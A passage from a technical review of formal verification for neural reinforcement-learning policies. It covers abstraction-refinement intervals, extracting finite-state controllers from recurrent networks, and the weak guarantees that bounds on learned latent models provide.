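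The argument from the previous section still applies across rounds, because splitting the start states also separates concrete states that used to share an abstract state. In the worst case, each abstract state eventually contains one concrete state. The model is then exact, every path in it is real, and all paths from an abstract start state share a concrete start state, so none of the checks can fail. Vinzent and colleagues leave systems with real-valued variables to future work.

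### From one limit to an interval

For users who want to know how risky a policy is without setting a limit in advance, a second version of the tool narrows an interval that contains the worst-case unsafety probability. Each abstract model gives an upper bound, and each set of paths that passes all the checks gives a lower bound. The tool raises or lowers its working limit in small steps, keeps the predicates it has already found, and stops when the interval is no wider than one step.

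In the robot example, with a step of 0.01 and a working limit that starts at 0, the merged model gives the interval [0, 0.3]. Splitting N lowers the upper end to 0.048. The path through n2 is real and raises the lower end to 0.03. Adding the path through n1 raises the lower end to 0.048, which equals the upper end.

Finding the whole interval can take only slightly longer than testing a single limit. For one policy with 64 neurons per layer, testing a single limit took between 7,119 and 7,328 seconds, depending on the limit, and finding the interval took 7,553. A single limit is much quicker to test when it lies far above the true probability. For another policy, confirming a limit of 0.5 took 399 seconds, while finding the interval took 1,145. In one case, the gradual search established an upper bound of 0.5 in 2,056 seconds, while the direct test of that limit ran out of time or memory.

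### Results for 32 policies

The experiments reuse the blocks, 8-puzzle and truck problems, changed so that chance can cause a failure. Blocks may drop onto the table, which must not hold too many of them. Tiles may slip into forbidden positions. A truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The step is 0.05, and the network sizes and the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB per run are the same as in the 2023 experiments.

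Some of the policies follow the rule from the previous section and pick the highest-scoring allowed action. The others stop when they pick a disallowed action. The table shows some of the results. The path counts come from the workshop version of the paper by Vinzent and colleagues.

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Restricted to allowed actions | Interval | Time | Largest path set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
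| 4 blocks | 16 | no | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 s | 75 |
| 4 blocks | 16 | yes | [0.41, 0.65] | not finished | 74,220 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | no | [0.17, 0.19] | 2.1 h | 5 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | no | [0.27, 0.3] | 4.0 h | 258 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | no | [0.86, 1] | not finished | 420,997 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | no | [0.95, 1] | 8.7 h | 29 |
| 8-puzzle | 64 | yes | [0.95, 1] | 2.7 h | 209,271 |
| Truck | 16 | no | [0.1, 1] | not finished | 2 |

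The tool finished on 16 of the 32 policies. For ten of those, the interval starts at 0.95 or higher, so the policy is almost certain to fail from at least one start state. This is useful to know but easier to prove, since a few likely paths are often enough. The other six intervals are narrow and lie between 0.17 and 0.41.

Five of the 16 unfinished runs still narrowed the interval to a width below 0.3. Ten ended at [0.1, 1], including all four truck policies. That interval shows that, from some start state, the policy fails at least 10% of the time and may always fail.

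No run produced an upper bound below 0.19. This is partly because the policies themselves are risky. For the one with the lowest upper bound, the tool also proved a lower bound of 0.17. Even so, the method has not yet certified a policy with a risk an engineer would accept, such as one failure in a thousand runs. A step of 0.05 would be far too coarse for that. Vinzent and colleagues also tried a step of 0.01 and found similar running times, though on the same risky policies.

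These probabilities are for the worst start state and the worst choices by the adversary, so a policy with an interval of [0.95, 1] may do well from most start states. Policies that are not restricted to allowed actions can look safer than they are, because the analysis again counts getting stuck as safe.

### Where the time goes

On six of the policies, the tool spent more than half of its time analysing counterexamples, and five of those runs didn't finish. Very large path sets are a common reason. On eight policies the set grew beyond 10,000 paths, and the largest reached 420,997. The probabilities of the paths in that largest set add up to at most 1, so they average less than 0.0000024 each.

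Changing the preset minimum for a path's probability would not have helped. The minimum applies only once the total probability of the collected paths exceeds the limit, and in every run the tool built its largest set of paths before that point. Chadha and Viswanathan described this weakness in 2008. Collecting paths one at a time is slow when an abstract counterexample spreads its probability over many long paths, however small the model is. Vinzent and colleagues suggest that more compact representations of path sets might help.

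Policies restricted to allowed actions are affected most. They account for six of the eight very large path sets, and the analysis remained unfinished for nine of the 13 such policies in the experiments. Vinzent and Hoffmann had already found that this restriction makes abstract transitions harder to compute, and here it also makes the counterexamples harder to analyse. This is unfortunate, because the restricted policies are the ones that don't look safer than they are by getting stuck.

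On the truck problem, the path sets never contained more than two paths. The tool spent almost all its counterexample time there testing whether the network follows a path, which took up to 9,193 seconds for one policy. For the four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, counterexample analysis took about one second of a run that lasted more than two hours. The tool spent most of the remaining time computing the abstract models, which requires many queries about the network.

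### General model checkers on the same problems

Vinzent and colleagues also gave the policies to five existing probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET. None of these tools accepts a neural network as input, so the team encoded each network as an additional component of the system, with a variable for each neuron's value and internal steps that compute the output. For the three tools that don't allow real-valued variables, the team had to round the neuron values, so the encoded policy may differ slightly from the original.

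With one exception, all five tools exceeded the time or memory limit on all 32 policies in every configuration. The exception was Storm, which listed states explicitly and solved a six-block problem in 180 seconds for a policy with 16 neurons per layer. The new tool took less than 80 seconds on the same policy. Storm's game-based abstraction-refinement loop was among the configurations that failed.

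The comparison shows that encoding a network neuron by neuron is a poor way to use a general model checker. Vinzent and colleagues did not test the approach used by tools like COOL-MC, which run the network on each state and pass only the finished Markov chain to Storm. That approach would have to handle the many start states in these problems and would not benefit from abstraction, but it avoids both the neuron variables and the solver queries about the network. For a policy that reaches few states, it could well be faster than refinement.

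## What is proved by checking a controller extracted from a recurrent network?

Every policy so far has chosen actions from the current state alone. Many policies receive only part of the state from their sensors, so they must also store information from earlier observations. Suppose our robot's sensors show only "edge" in both n1 and n2, but the robot passes a coloured mark on the way, green if n1 lies ahead and red if n2 does. To go slow in n1 and fast in n2, as before, the policy has to store the colour.

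The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the policy receives an observation of each state instead of the state itself. Neural policies for POMDPs are usually recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of real numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next and update it with each observation.

### Why the memory has to be finite

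A Markov chain that predicts what the robot does next now has to record both the state of the environment and the network's hidden state. Almost every history of observations can produce a different hidden state. With three possible observations, there are up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories of 20 steps, and a run without a time limit has infinitely many. Building the chain one state at a time, as COOL-MC does for memoryless policies, soon becomes impossible. Computing a recurrent policy's exact value is intractable in general (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*), so people usually estimate it by simulation.

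A finite-state controller avoids this problem. It has a finite set of memory nodes, and for each node and observation it specifies an action (or a probability for each action) and the next node. The robot needs two nodes, one for "saw green" and one for "saw red". A controller with N nodes in an environment with S states gives a Markov chain with at most S × N states, which a model checker can handle. The difficult step is extracting the controller from the network.

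### Learning a controller by asking questions

L* is an algorithm from 1987 that learns a finite automaton from a teacher that answers two types of question. For a membership query, the teacher gives the correct answer on one sequence. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether the learner's automaton is right and, if it isn't, supplies a sequence on which it is wrong.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Their networks read a sequence of symbols and either accept or reject it. For a policy, the symbols would be observations and the answer would be an action. The procedure is as follows:

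1. Keep a table whose rows are sequences and whose columns are possible continuations. Fill in each cell by running the network on the row's sequence followed by the column's.
2. Treat sequences with identical rows as the same node, since no continuation tried so far distinguishes them.
3. Extend each node's sequence by every possible symbol. If the result has a row unlike any existing one, add it as a new node, and repeat until no new nodes appear.
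4. Build the automaton and ask whether it matches the network.
5. If it doesn't, use the counterexample to add a column that separates sequences the table had wrongly merged, and continue from step 1.

For the robot, one useful continuation is "edge". The network goes slow at the edge after a green mark, whether or not a stretch of bare floor comes in between, so both histories belong to the same node. It goes fast at the edge after a red mark, so that history requires another node.

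Membership queries are easy because they only require running the network. Weiss and colleagues think exact equivalence queries are probably intractable, so they approximate them with a second automaton. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one of its states. The algorithm then explores both automata in parallel, running the network on the sequences it visits, and looks for conflicts.

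A sequence is a counterexample if the learned automaton and the network give different answers on it. A conflict also occurs when two sequences lead to the same region but to different nodes of the learned automaton. Some continuation must then produce different answers from the two nodes, and the algorithm runs the network on both sequences with that continuation added. Either the learned automaton is wrong about one of them, which gives a counterexample, or the region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the algorithm splits the region. The algorithm accepts the learned automaton when it finishes exploring without a conflict.

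This looks like counterexample-guided refinement, but as Weiss and colleagues point out, when the algorithm accepts an automaton, that doesn't prove the automaton is equivalent to the network. The algorithm explores onwards from only one hidden state in each region, and the others may behave differently. In 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one of the others, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

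The counterexamples, on the other hand, are always real, because the algorithm checks each one by running the network. This makes extraction useful for finding mistakes. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the algorithm found that the network accepted "25.net". But it never found a good automaton for this network, and the last one it proposed within the 400-second limit had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training data.

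### Making the network's own memory discrete

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, instead modify the network so that its memory can take only finitely many values. Their tool is a quantized bottleneck, a small network that compresses a hidden state into a few neurons, rounds each of them to −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstructs the hidden state as well as it can. The method has six steps:

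1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and the features it computes from its observations.
2. Train one bottleneck to reproduce the hidden states and another to reproduce the observation features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that the memory and the observations have to pass through them at every step.
4. If the policy now performs worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
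5. Run the modified policy, and record in a table which discrete memory state follows which, for each discrete observation.
6. Merge memory states that behave identically.

A bottleneck of B three-valued neurons allows at most 3ᴮ memory nodes. Eight neurons allow 6,561, but the number that occurs in practice is often far smaller. For the video game Pong, three memory states and ten observations were enough for a perfect policy. Koul and colleagues also tested small artificial tasks with known memory requirements. The modified network scored perfectly in every case but one, where it reached 98%. In that case, neither bottleneck lowered the score on its own, so the loss came from the two reconstruction errors combined.

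The table in step 5 contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs. A model checker follows every observation sequence that the environment permits, including rare ones that the runs missed, so the controller needs a rule for the missing entries. With Koul and colleagues' design, one could fill them in correctly by running the modified network from the relevant memory state, because the bottleneck lies inside the memory loop and the next discrete state depends only on the current one and the observation. The finished table would describe the modified network exactly, but not the original.

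### Checking the controller and repairing it

Koul and colleagues wanted to understand their policies. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, adapted the bottleneck for verification. They assume a known POMDP with finitely many observations, so they need only the bottleneck for the memory. They extract a controller and combine it with the POMDP into a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state s and a memory node n. Write z for the observation in s, α(a|n, z) for the controller's probability of action a, and Tr(s, a, s′) for the environment's transition probability, as before. Then

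P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = the sum, over all actions a that take the controller from n to n′, of α(a|n, z) × Tr(s, a, s′).

For the robot with its two-node controller, the unsafety probability on this chain is again 0.048.

If the chain fails the requirement, the controller may have too little memory to imitate the network, or the network itself may be bad. The method has to decide which. It collects the critical pairs, meaning the pairs of state and node from which the chain does badly, and measures how decided the controller is there. The measure is the entropy of its action probabilities:

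H = −(the sum, over all actions a, of α(a|n, z) × log α(a|n, z)),

with the number of actions as the base of the logarithm, so that H lies between 0 and 1. For two actions, a 50–50 choice has entropy 1, a 90–10 choice has 0.47, and a certain choice has 0.

The 2020 preprint contradicts itself about how to use this number. Its introduction and worked example call for retraining when the entropy is high, but its outline of the method adds memory instead. The longer journal version, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021), consistently retrains the network if the average entropy over the critical pairs is above a threshold, and otherwise adds memory nodes. This rule makes more sense, because near-random choices in critical states suggest that the network never learned what to do there, which extra memory can't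 fix. When the choices are confident but bad, this suggests that the controller has merged histories that call for different actions.

In the paper's worked example, an agent starts in one of three states that look identical and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. Its choices are deterministic, so their entropy is 0. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the method adds a node. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

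When the entropy rule selects retraining, the method generates new training runs that start from the critical states. The rule is a heuristic, but a bad choice only wastes time and doesn't invalidate the verification results, because the model checker examines every new controller from scratch.

### How well the extracted controllers did

Carr and colleagues always ran ten rounds of improvement and reported the best result. In the navigation tasks, an agent that sees only its surroundings must cross a grid to a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or a moving one. In the slippery task, the agent must keep travelling between two places without hitting an obstacle, although it sometimes slides sideways. They compared against a version of PRISM that searches directly for a near-optimal policy. The table gives some of the journal version's results.

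| Task | States in the model | PRISM: success probability | PRISM: time | Extracted controller: success probability | Extracted controller: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 × 3 | 333 | 0.84 | 74 s | 0.80 | 123 s |
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 | 1,035 s | 0.92 | 160 s |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | – | 0.95 | 312 s |
| Navigation, 10 × 10 | 49,060 | out of memory | – | 0.85 | 2,561 s |
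| Navigation, 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | – | 0.97 | 61,350 s |
| Slippery, 4 × 4 | 460 | 0.90 | 5 s | 0.80 | 180 s |

The method handles much larger models than direct search, but it exceeded its limit of 100,000 seconds on the 40 × 40 grid. Model checking takes very little of the running time. On the 5 × 5 grid, it took about two of the 312 seconds, while training took two thirds.

These proofs are about the controllers, but they often establish only weak safety claims. A success probability of 0.85 means 15% of runs hit something or never arrive. Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of the optimum, but the controller's success probability is 0.04 lower than PRISM's on the 3 × 3 grid and 0.10 lower on the slippery task.

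### The proof covers the controller, not the network

This method uses a given environment model and analyzes the chain as exactly as COOL-MC does. Only the policy is learned, and the extracted controller replaces it. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees "do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy". They still call their method sound because each check is a valid proof about the controller. However, the controller is not a sound abstraction of the network in the sense used here, because it can be safer than the network.

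Suppose extraction gives our robot a one-node controller that always goes slow. Its unsafety probability is 0.02, while the network's is 0.048. With a limit of 0.04, the controller passes but the network fails, so checking only the controller misses the network's violation.

Measuring how often the controller and the network agree may not reveal the problem. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions per run, nine on a safe path and the last at the edge. The two agree on the first nine and differ at the edge only in n2, which the robot enters in 10% of runs, so they agree on 99% of decisions. If going fast in n2 always ended in a fall, the network's unsafety probability would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118, nearly six times the controller's, and agreement would still be 99%.

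High enough agreement does give some guarantee. Let ε be the average rate at which two deterministic policies disagree, measured along runs of either one, and let k be the number of decisions per run. The two policies behave identically until they first disagree, so their probabilities of being unsafe differ by at most the probability that they ever disagree during a run, which is at most k × ε. For the robot this gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the network's risk is at most 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Lowering that bound to the limit of 0.04 would require 99.8% agreement, or 99.998% with 1,000 decisions per run. An agreement rate measured on recorded runs is only an estimate ("Which errors does learning add, and which can be bounded?" covers this).

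Weiss and colleagues extracted automata that agreed closely with their networks but still had a systematic error. They trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses, using examples nested up to 11 deep. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training examples but handled nesting correctly only to depth 8, so the remaining errors were concentrated in the sequences that need the most memory. When Weiss and colleagues replaced their equivalence check with random sampling, agreement was still 87% and 94%, but the automata handled nesting correctly only to depths 2 and 3.

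### Deploying the controller instead

An operator can avoid this problem by installing the extracted controller in place of the network. The policy that runs is then the one that was checked.

LEXPOP, a method by Hudák and colleagues, trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, extracts a controller from recorded behaviour, and computes the controller's exact value in Storm. They report that the extracted controllers often perform about as well as the original networks, and that LEXPOP outperforms existing POMDP solvers on problems with large state spaces. An extended version takes a finite set of possible environment models. It finds the model in which the current controller does worst, adds that model to the training set, and repeats. The final guarantee holds for every model in the given set, which gives some protection against errors in the environment model if the set includes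 a model close to the real environment.

The loss in performance varies between problems. In a maze with 23 states, Carr and colleagues' controller needed 13.29 steps on average, about 10% more than the best solver's 12.04. In one version of RockSample, in which a rover must decide which rocks are worth drilling, its reward was 15.00, 22% below a standard solver's 19.23.

Some of that loss doesn't come from extraction. Carr and colleagues trained their networks on runs from a policy that could see the full state. Such a policy never needs to inspect a rock before drilling, so the training runs contained no inspections until the team added some artificially. Too little memory also lowers the reward. In a larger version of RockSample, the best one-node controller drilled nothing and drove to the exit for a reward of 10, while controllers with more nodes earned almost twice as much. In most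 of their tasks, adding nodes beyond six to eight brought little improvement.

For a policy that acts on camera images, the finite controller isn't the whole policy. Something still has to turn each image into one of finitely many observations, and in Koul and colleagues' design that is a neural network. The proof then needs a model of which observation this network produces in which state, and errors in that model affect the result in the same way as errors in the environment model. (Policies distilled inside a learned model of the environment raise a similar issue, covered in "How much does a learned latent model guarantee?".)

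### Learning a controller that only has to be safe

If the operator is going to deploy the extracted controller itself, it doesn't have to imitate anything faithfully. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. Its method, CPLUS, uses a version of L* that learns controllers. DESPOT, a planner that simulates possible futures and recommends an action, answers the membership queries. For the equivalence query, Storm checks whether the controller is safe enough, rather than whether it matches the planner. The algorithm stops when the controller passes this check.

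In their example, a robot starts at the left of a grid four cells wide. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, and the robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always moves right. The probability that the first four moves all succeed and take the robot off the grid is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, already more than the permitted 0.3. The algorithm searches this path for a point where the planner would have acted differently, and finds that the planner turns after three moves. It adds the corresponding column to its table and obtains a controller with four nodes, which is safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and Storm accepts it.

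Chakraborty and colleagues contrast this with black-box checking, in which a learner builds a model of an existing system and a model checker examines the model. Passing that check is not enough, because someone still has to show that the model matches the system. An operator who extracts a controller but keeps running the recurrent network must likewise show that the two match. CPLUS requires no such match, and its final controller may differ from the planner's policy. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the algorithm finds a safe controller whenever the planner's policy needs only finite memory and is safe by at least a small margin. If the planner has no safe policy, the algorithm may stop without finding a controller or never finish.

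In the experiments, CPLUS did best where a controller needs many nodes. For a robot that has to go right 50 times and then down, it found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. PAYNT did better where small controllers suffice. It reached a safety probability of 0.5 almost instantly on four of five random 20 × 20 grids with holes to avoid, while CPLUS did so on none. L* also slows down as the number of possible observations grows. Most of the certified thresholds are also low. The team used a threshold of 0.5 for most of its benchmarks, which allows the controller to fail in almost half of all runs.

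### Could a proof cover the recurrent network itself?

An operator who wants to keep the network needs a derived abstraction of it. One method unrolls the network over a fixed number of steps and treats it as one deep network without memory, but the queries grow with each additional step. Another encloses the possible hidden states in regions, as the methods for memoryless policies do with environment states.

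Marzari and colleagues point out that such regions usually contain hidden states that no real history produces. Suppose our robot's network stores the mark as a single number, 0.8 after green and −0.8 after red. A verifier that encloses both in the interval from −0.8 to 0.8 must also check 0. If the network would steer straight off the platform at 0, the verifier reports a danger that can never occur. Splitting the interval would remove this false alarm, but real hidden states have many dimensions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Existing methods also have no general way to tell whether some history leads to a given hidden state, so it is hard to identify such alarms as false.

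Extraction from recorded runs has the opposite weakness. All the hidden states it uses come from histories that really happened, but it can miss those that only rare histories produce, and with them a violation. (For attempts to find and repair such omissions, see "Can refinement repair a learned abstraction?".)

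## How much does a learned latent model guarantee?

Carr and colleagues learned a controller but took the environment model as given. Often nobody has written such a model, and if the states are also continuous, a verifier has no list of states to explore and no equations to over-approximate. Some researchers therefore train neural networks to produce a finite state space. One network compresses each real state into a short string of bits, and another learns which strings tend to follow which. Together they form a latent model, whose states are these bit strings.

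*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) introduced a model of this kind, the variational auto-encoded MDP. A second version, the Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP, followed in 2023. Both come with a bound on how far the latent model can differ from the real environment. How much a verification result on the latent model tells us about the real environment depends on how tight that bound is.

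### Learning the states

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the code. The variational version runs the trained policy in the environment, records what happens, and uses the recordings to train:

- an encoder that turns each state into a code;
- a transition model that gives the probability of each next code after each action;
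- a reward model that predicts the reward from the code and the action;
- a distilled policy that imitates the original but sees only the code;
- decoders that reconstruct the real states and actions.

If the actions are continuous, such as engine thrust, the method also learns a small set of latent actions and a network that maps each one to a real action.

Each code reserves some bits for labels such as "unsafe". The encoder copies a state's labels exactly into these bits, so an unsafe state never shares a code with a safe one. Someone still has to supply the rule that labels each state. The encoder can set the remaining bits freely. The experiments used codes of 9 to 16 bits, which allow 512 to 65,536 latent states, few enough for a model checker to handle.

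The training objective measures how badly the decoders reconstruct the recordings and how far the code of each next state is from the transition model's prediction. Giving every state the same code makes prediction trivially easy, and training tends toward this solution, a failure called posterior collapse. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, ordinary sampling of the recordings left only two codes in use. Delgrange and colleagues avoided this by gradually phasing in the prediction part of the objective, rewarding the encoder for using many codes, and replaying transitions with rare codes more often.

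The Wasserstein version replaces the variational objective, which collapsed easily, learned slowly and estimated the dynamics poorly. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The new objective minimises a Wasserstein distance between the original policy's behaviour in the environment and the distilled policy's behaviour in the latent model, so it is more closely tied to the quantities in the bound.

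In both versions, the model checker analyzes the distilled policy, so an operator has to deploy that policy together with the encoder, as with the extracted controllers in the previous section.

### How different are two states?

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for every action, the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. (A stricter version also requires equal rewards.) A learned model will rarely match the environment so perfectly, so the bounds use a bisimulation distance, which measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. For a fixed policy and a property about labels, the distance d is

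- d(s₁, s₂) = 1 if the labels of s₁ and s₂ differ;
- d(s₁, s₂) = γ × the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, measured with d itself, in every other case.

The discount factor γ is below 1, often 0.99, and makes later differences count for less. In our robot example, the robot falls with probability 0.02 from n1 and 0.3 from n2. "Fallen" and "goal" have different labels, so they are at distance 1. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.28 of the probability over that distance, so with γ = 0.99, d(n1, n2) = 0.99 × 0.28 ≈ 0.277.

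Computing this distance between a continuous environment and its latent model is intractable, so Delgrange and colleagues bound it with two losses that compare the models one step at a time. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the latent one. The transition loss L_P is the average distance between the latent model's predicted distribution over the next code and the distribution produced by taking a step in the real environment and encoding the result. Because the codes are discrete, L_P uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Both losses are averaged over the states that the distilled policy visits.

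### The bound, and why it is an average

For the Wasserstein version, the average bisimulation distance between a state and its code is at most

(L_R + γ × L_P) / (1 − γ).

A safety check doesn't involve rewards. For the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound without L_R:

average gap ≤ γ × L_P / (1 − γ).

To see why the bound has this form, let G be the average gap between the true value of a state and the value of its code in the latent model. In an unsafe state both values are 1, so the gap is zero. In any other state, the gap can come from the latent model predicting the wrong next code, which adds at most L_P on average, or from the gap at the next state. Both arise one step later, so they are multiplied by γ. In the long run, the next states have the same distribution as the current ones, so their average gap is also G. This gives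 G ≤ γ × L_P + γ × G, and solving for G gives the bound.

The last step only works for an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. This long-run distribution exists because runs end and restart. A rarely visited state can have a large gap without affecting the average much, which matters for safety because dangerous states are often rare.

Suppose the platform is icy at n2, so even a slow robot falls there with probability 0.3, and suppose the robot enters n2 in only one run in 1,000. The encoder gives n1 and n2 the same code, and the distilled policy goes slow in both. From the recordings, the latent model learns a fall probability of 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0203 for that code, but the real risk in n2 is about 15 times as high. L_P is still only about 0.00019 when the first move and the restart are counted as well, and with γ = 0.99 the average gap is at most 0.018.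 This small average bound doesn't reveal the higher risk at n2.

Delgrange and colleagues also bound the gap between any two individual states with the same code. Write ξ(s) for the long-run share of time the policy spends in s. Then

gap between s₁ and s₂ ≤ γ × L_P / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)).

The robot spends about one step in 3,000 in n2, so the bound for n1 and n2 is about 0.018 × 3,003 ≈ 55, while the true gap is 0.277. There is no finite bound for a state the policy never visits.

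### The published numbers

The 2023 results include these figures for CartPole and LunarLander, where the policy lands a simulated spacecraft. The last column is the discounted failure probability that the model checker computed on the latent model. The two columns before it use γ = 0.99.

| Task | L_R | L_P | Bound with rewards | Bound for reachability | Verified failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
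| CartPole | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| LunarLander | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 0.070 |

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so a bound of 13 or 40 on their difference is uninformative. The bound is consistent with any real failure value for LunarLander from 0 to 1.

The reachability bound falls below 1 only if L_P is below about 0.0101, which is 13 times smaller than LunarLander's L_P and 40 times smaller than CartPole's. Confirming a limit such as 0.1 requires a much smaller L_P. LunarLander's verified value is 0.070, so the gap can be at most 0.03, which requires an L_P of about 0.0003, more than 400 times smaller than the published one.

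The variational version has the same difficulty. Its estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs on five control tasks, which gives reachability bounds between 20 and 59. Delgrange and colleagues write that these loss values themselves bound the average distance and the value difference. This is true under their formula only if γ is at most 0.5, because the factor γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 1 for larger γ.

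Choosing a different γ doesn't help. With LunarLander's loss, the bound drops below 1 once γ is below about 0.88, but a failure 50 steps ahead then has only about 0.002 times the weight of an immediate one. Without discounting, the same argument bounds the average gap for failure within k steps by k × L_P. That bound exceeds 1 after eight steps for LunarLander and after three for CartPole.

### A discounted value is not a probability

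The verified failure values are also discounted, with a failure after t steps counting as γᵗ instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 343 has a failure value of 0.032, the same as CartPole's, and one that is certain to fail at step 265 has LunarLander's value of 0.070. So even if the latent model were perfect, these values would not establish that failure is unlikely.

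Discounted failure values limit the risk over a fixed number of steps. A failure within k steps counts for at least γᵏ, so its probability is at most the failure value divided by γᵏ. For CartPole's latent model and 200 steps, this gives 0.032 / 0.134 ≈ 0.24. As γ approaches 1, the failure value approaches the undiscounted failure probability that safety requirements concern, but the bound on the model's error grows without limit.

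### What the bounds are for

Delgrange and colleagues aim to measure the gap between the distilled policy's behavior in the environment and in the latent model. They say that measuring this gap allows results from the model checker to carry over to the real system. They deliberately average over visited states so that the bound covers the states the policy is likely to meet. In the experiments, they use the losses more modestly, to choose the latent model with the best trade-off between low losses and high reward for the distilled policy.

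That use makes sense even when the bound is above 1, since a lower loss still gives a lower bound. But the loss they compute depends on more than the model's quality. Measuring L_P directly would require many next states sampled from the same state, so they instead estimate an upper limit on it, which is 1 minus the average probability the latent model gave to the code that came next.

This estimate stays high in a random environment, however good the model is. For example, a perfect latent model of our original robot, with separate codes for n1 and n2, assigns the code that actually follows the first move a probability of 0.9 in 90% of runs and 0.1 in the rest. The average is 0.82, which adds 0.18 to the loss. The corresponding losses are about 0.04 in n1 and 0.42 in n2. Averaged over a run and its restart, the estimate is 0.086, although the true L_P is 0. At γ = 0.99, this gives a bound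 of 8.5, and more data wouldn't lower it.

A bound far above 1 is therefore not evidence that the latent model is bad. But a guarantee requires a computable bound, and the one available here is too large to provide it.

Counting how often the distilled policy fails in the environment is a more direct way to estimate the risk. Anyone who can compute the loss estimate can do this, because that estimate also requires running the policy there. By Hoeffding's inequality, which the loss estimate also uses, 600 independent runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure probability exceeds the observed rate by at most 0.05. ("Which errors does learning add, and which can be bounded?" covers such intervals.) The latent model adds the ability to check new properties or plan new tasks without running the policy again for each one.

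### Planning with latent models

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) later uses latent models for planning. An agent has to cross many rooms to reach a goal while avoiding moving adversaries. The map is known, but the dynamics inside the rooms are not. The method trains a separate policy for leaving a room in each direction. A planner then uses the map and the success values from the latent models to choose a direction in each room. The policies learn on the codes from the start, while the encoder is still training, so there is no original policy to distil.

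This work also replaces the average over all visited states with a bound for the start of a run, which is closer to what a safety requirement asks:

gap at the start ≤ L_P × (average episode length) / (1 − γ).

The episode length appears for the same reason that 1/ξ appears in the bound for individual states. The policy visits the start once per episode, so the fraction of time it spends there is 1 divided by the episode length.

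The new bound is on the right quantity but is even looser. The estimated L_P was between 0.48 and 0.78 for the four directions in a grid world, and between 0.32 and 0.48 in a version of the video game Doom where the agent sees only images and a few readings such as its health. With γ = 0.99, even the smallest of these values gives a bound of 32 times the average episode length. The amount of data needed is also a problem. About 15,000 suitably sampled transitions are enough to estimate the loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, but estimating the average value gap to the same precision takes about 147 million, because dividing by 1 − γ also magnifies the sampling error.

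Delgrange and colleagues also ran the finished controllers in the real environments, which allows a direct test of the latent models. The table compares the discounted success value that the latent model predicted with the observed value. A life point lets the agent survive one more hit.

| Environment | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life point | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
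| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 life points | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 life points | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 life points | 0.03 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 adversaries | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions were good in Doom, even when the number of adversaries rose from 8 to 20 and the policies and latent models stayed the same. In the grid world they were far too high, by a factor of 43 in the second row. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed value and the undiscounted success rate. But the latent model is supposed to predict the discounted value, which it overestimated every time.

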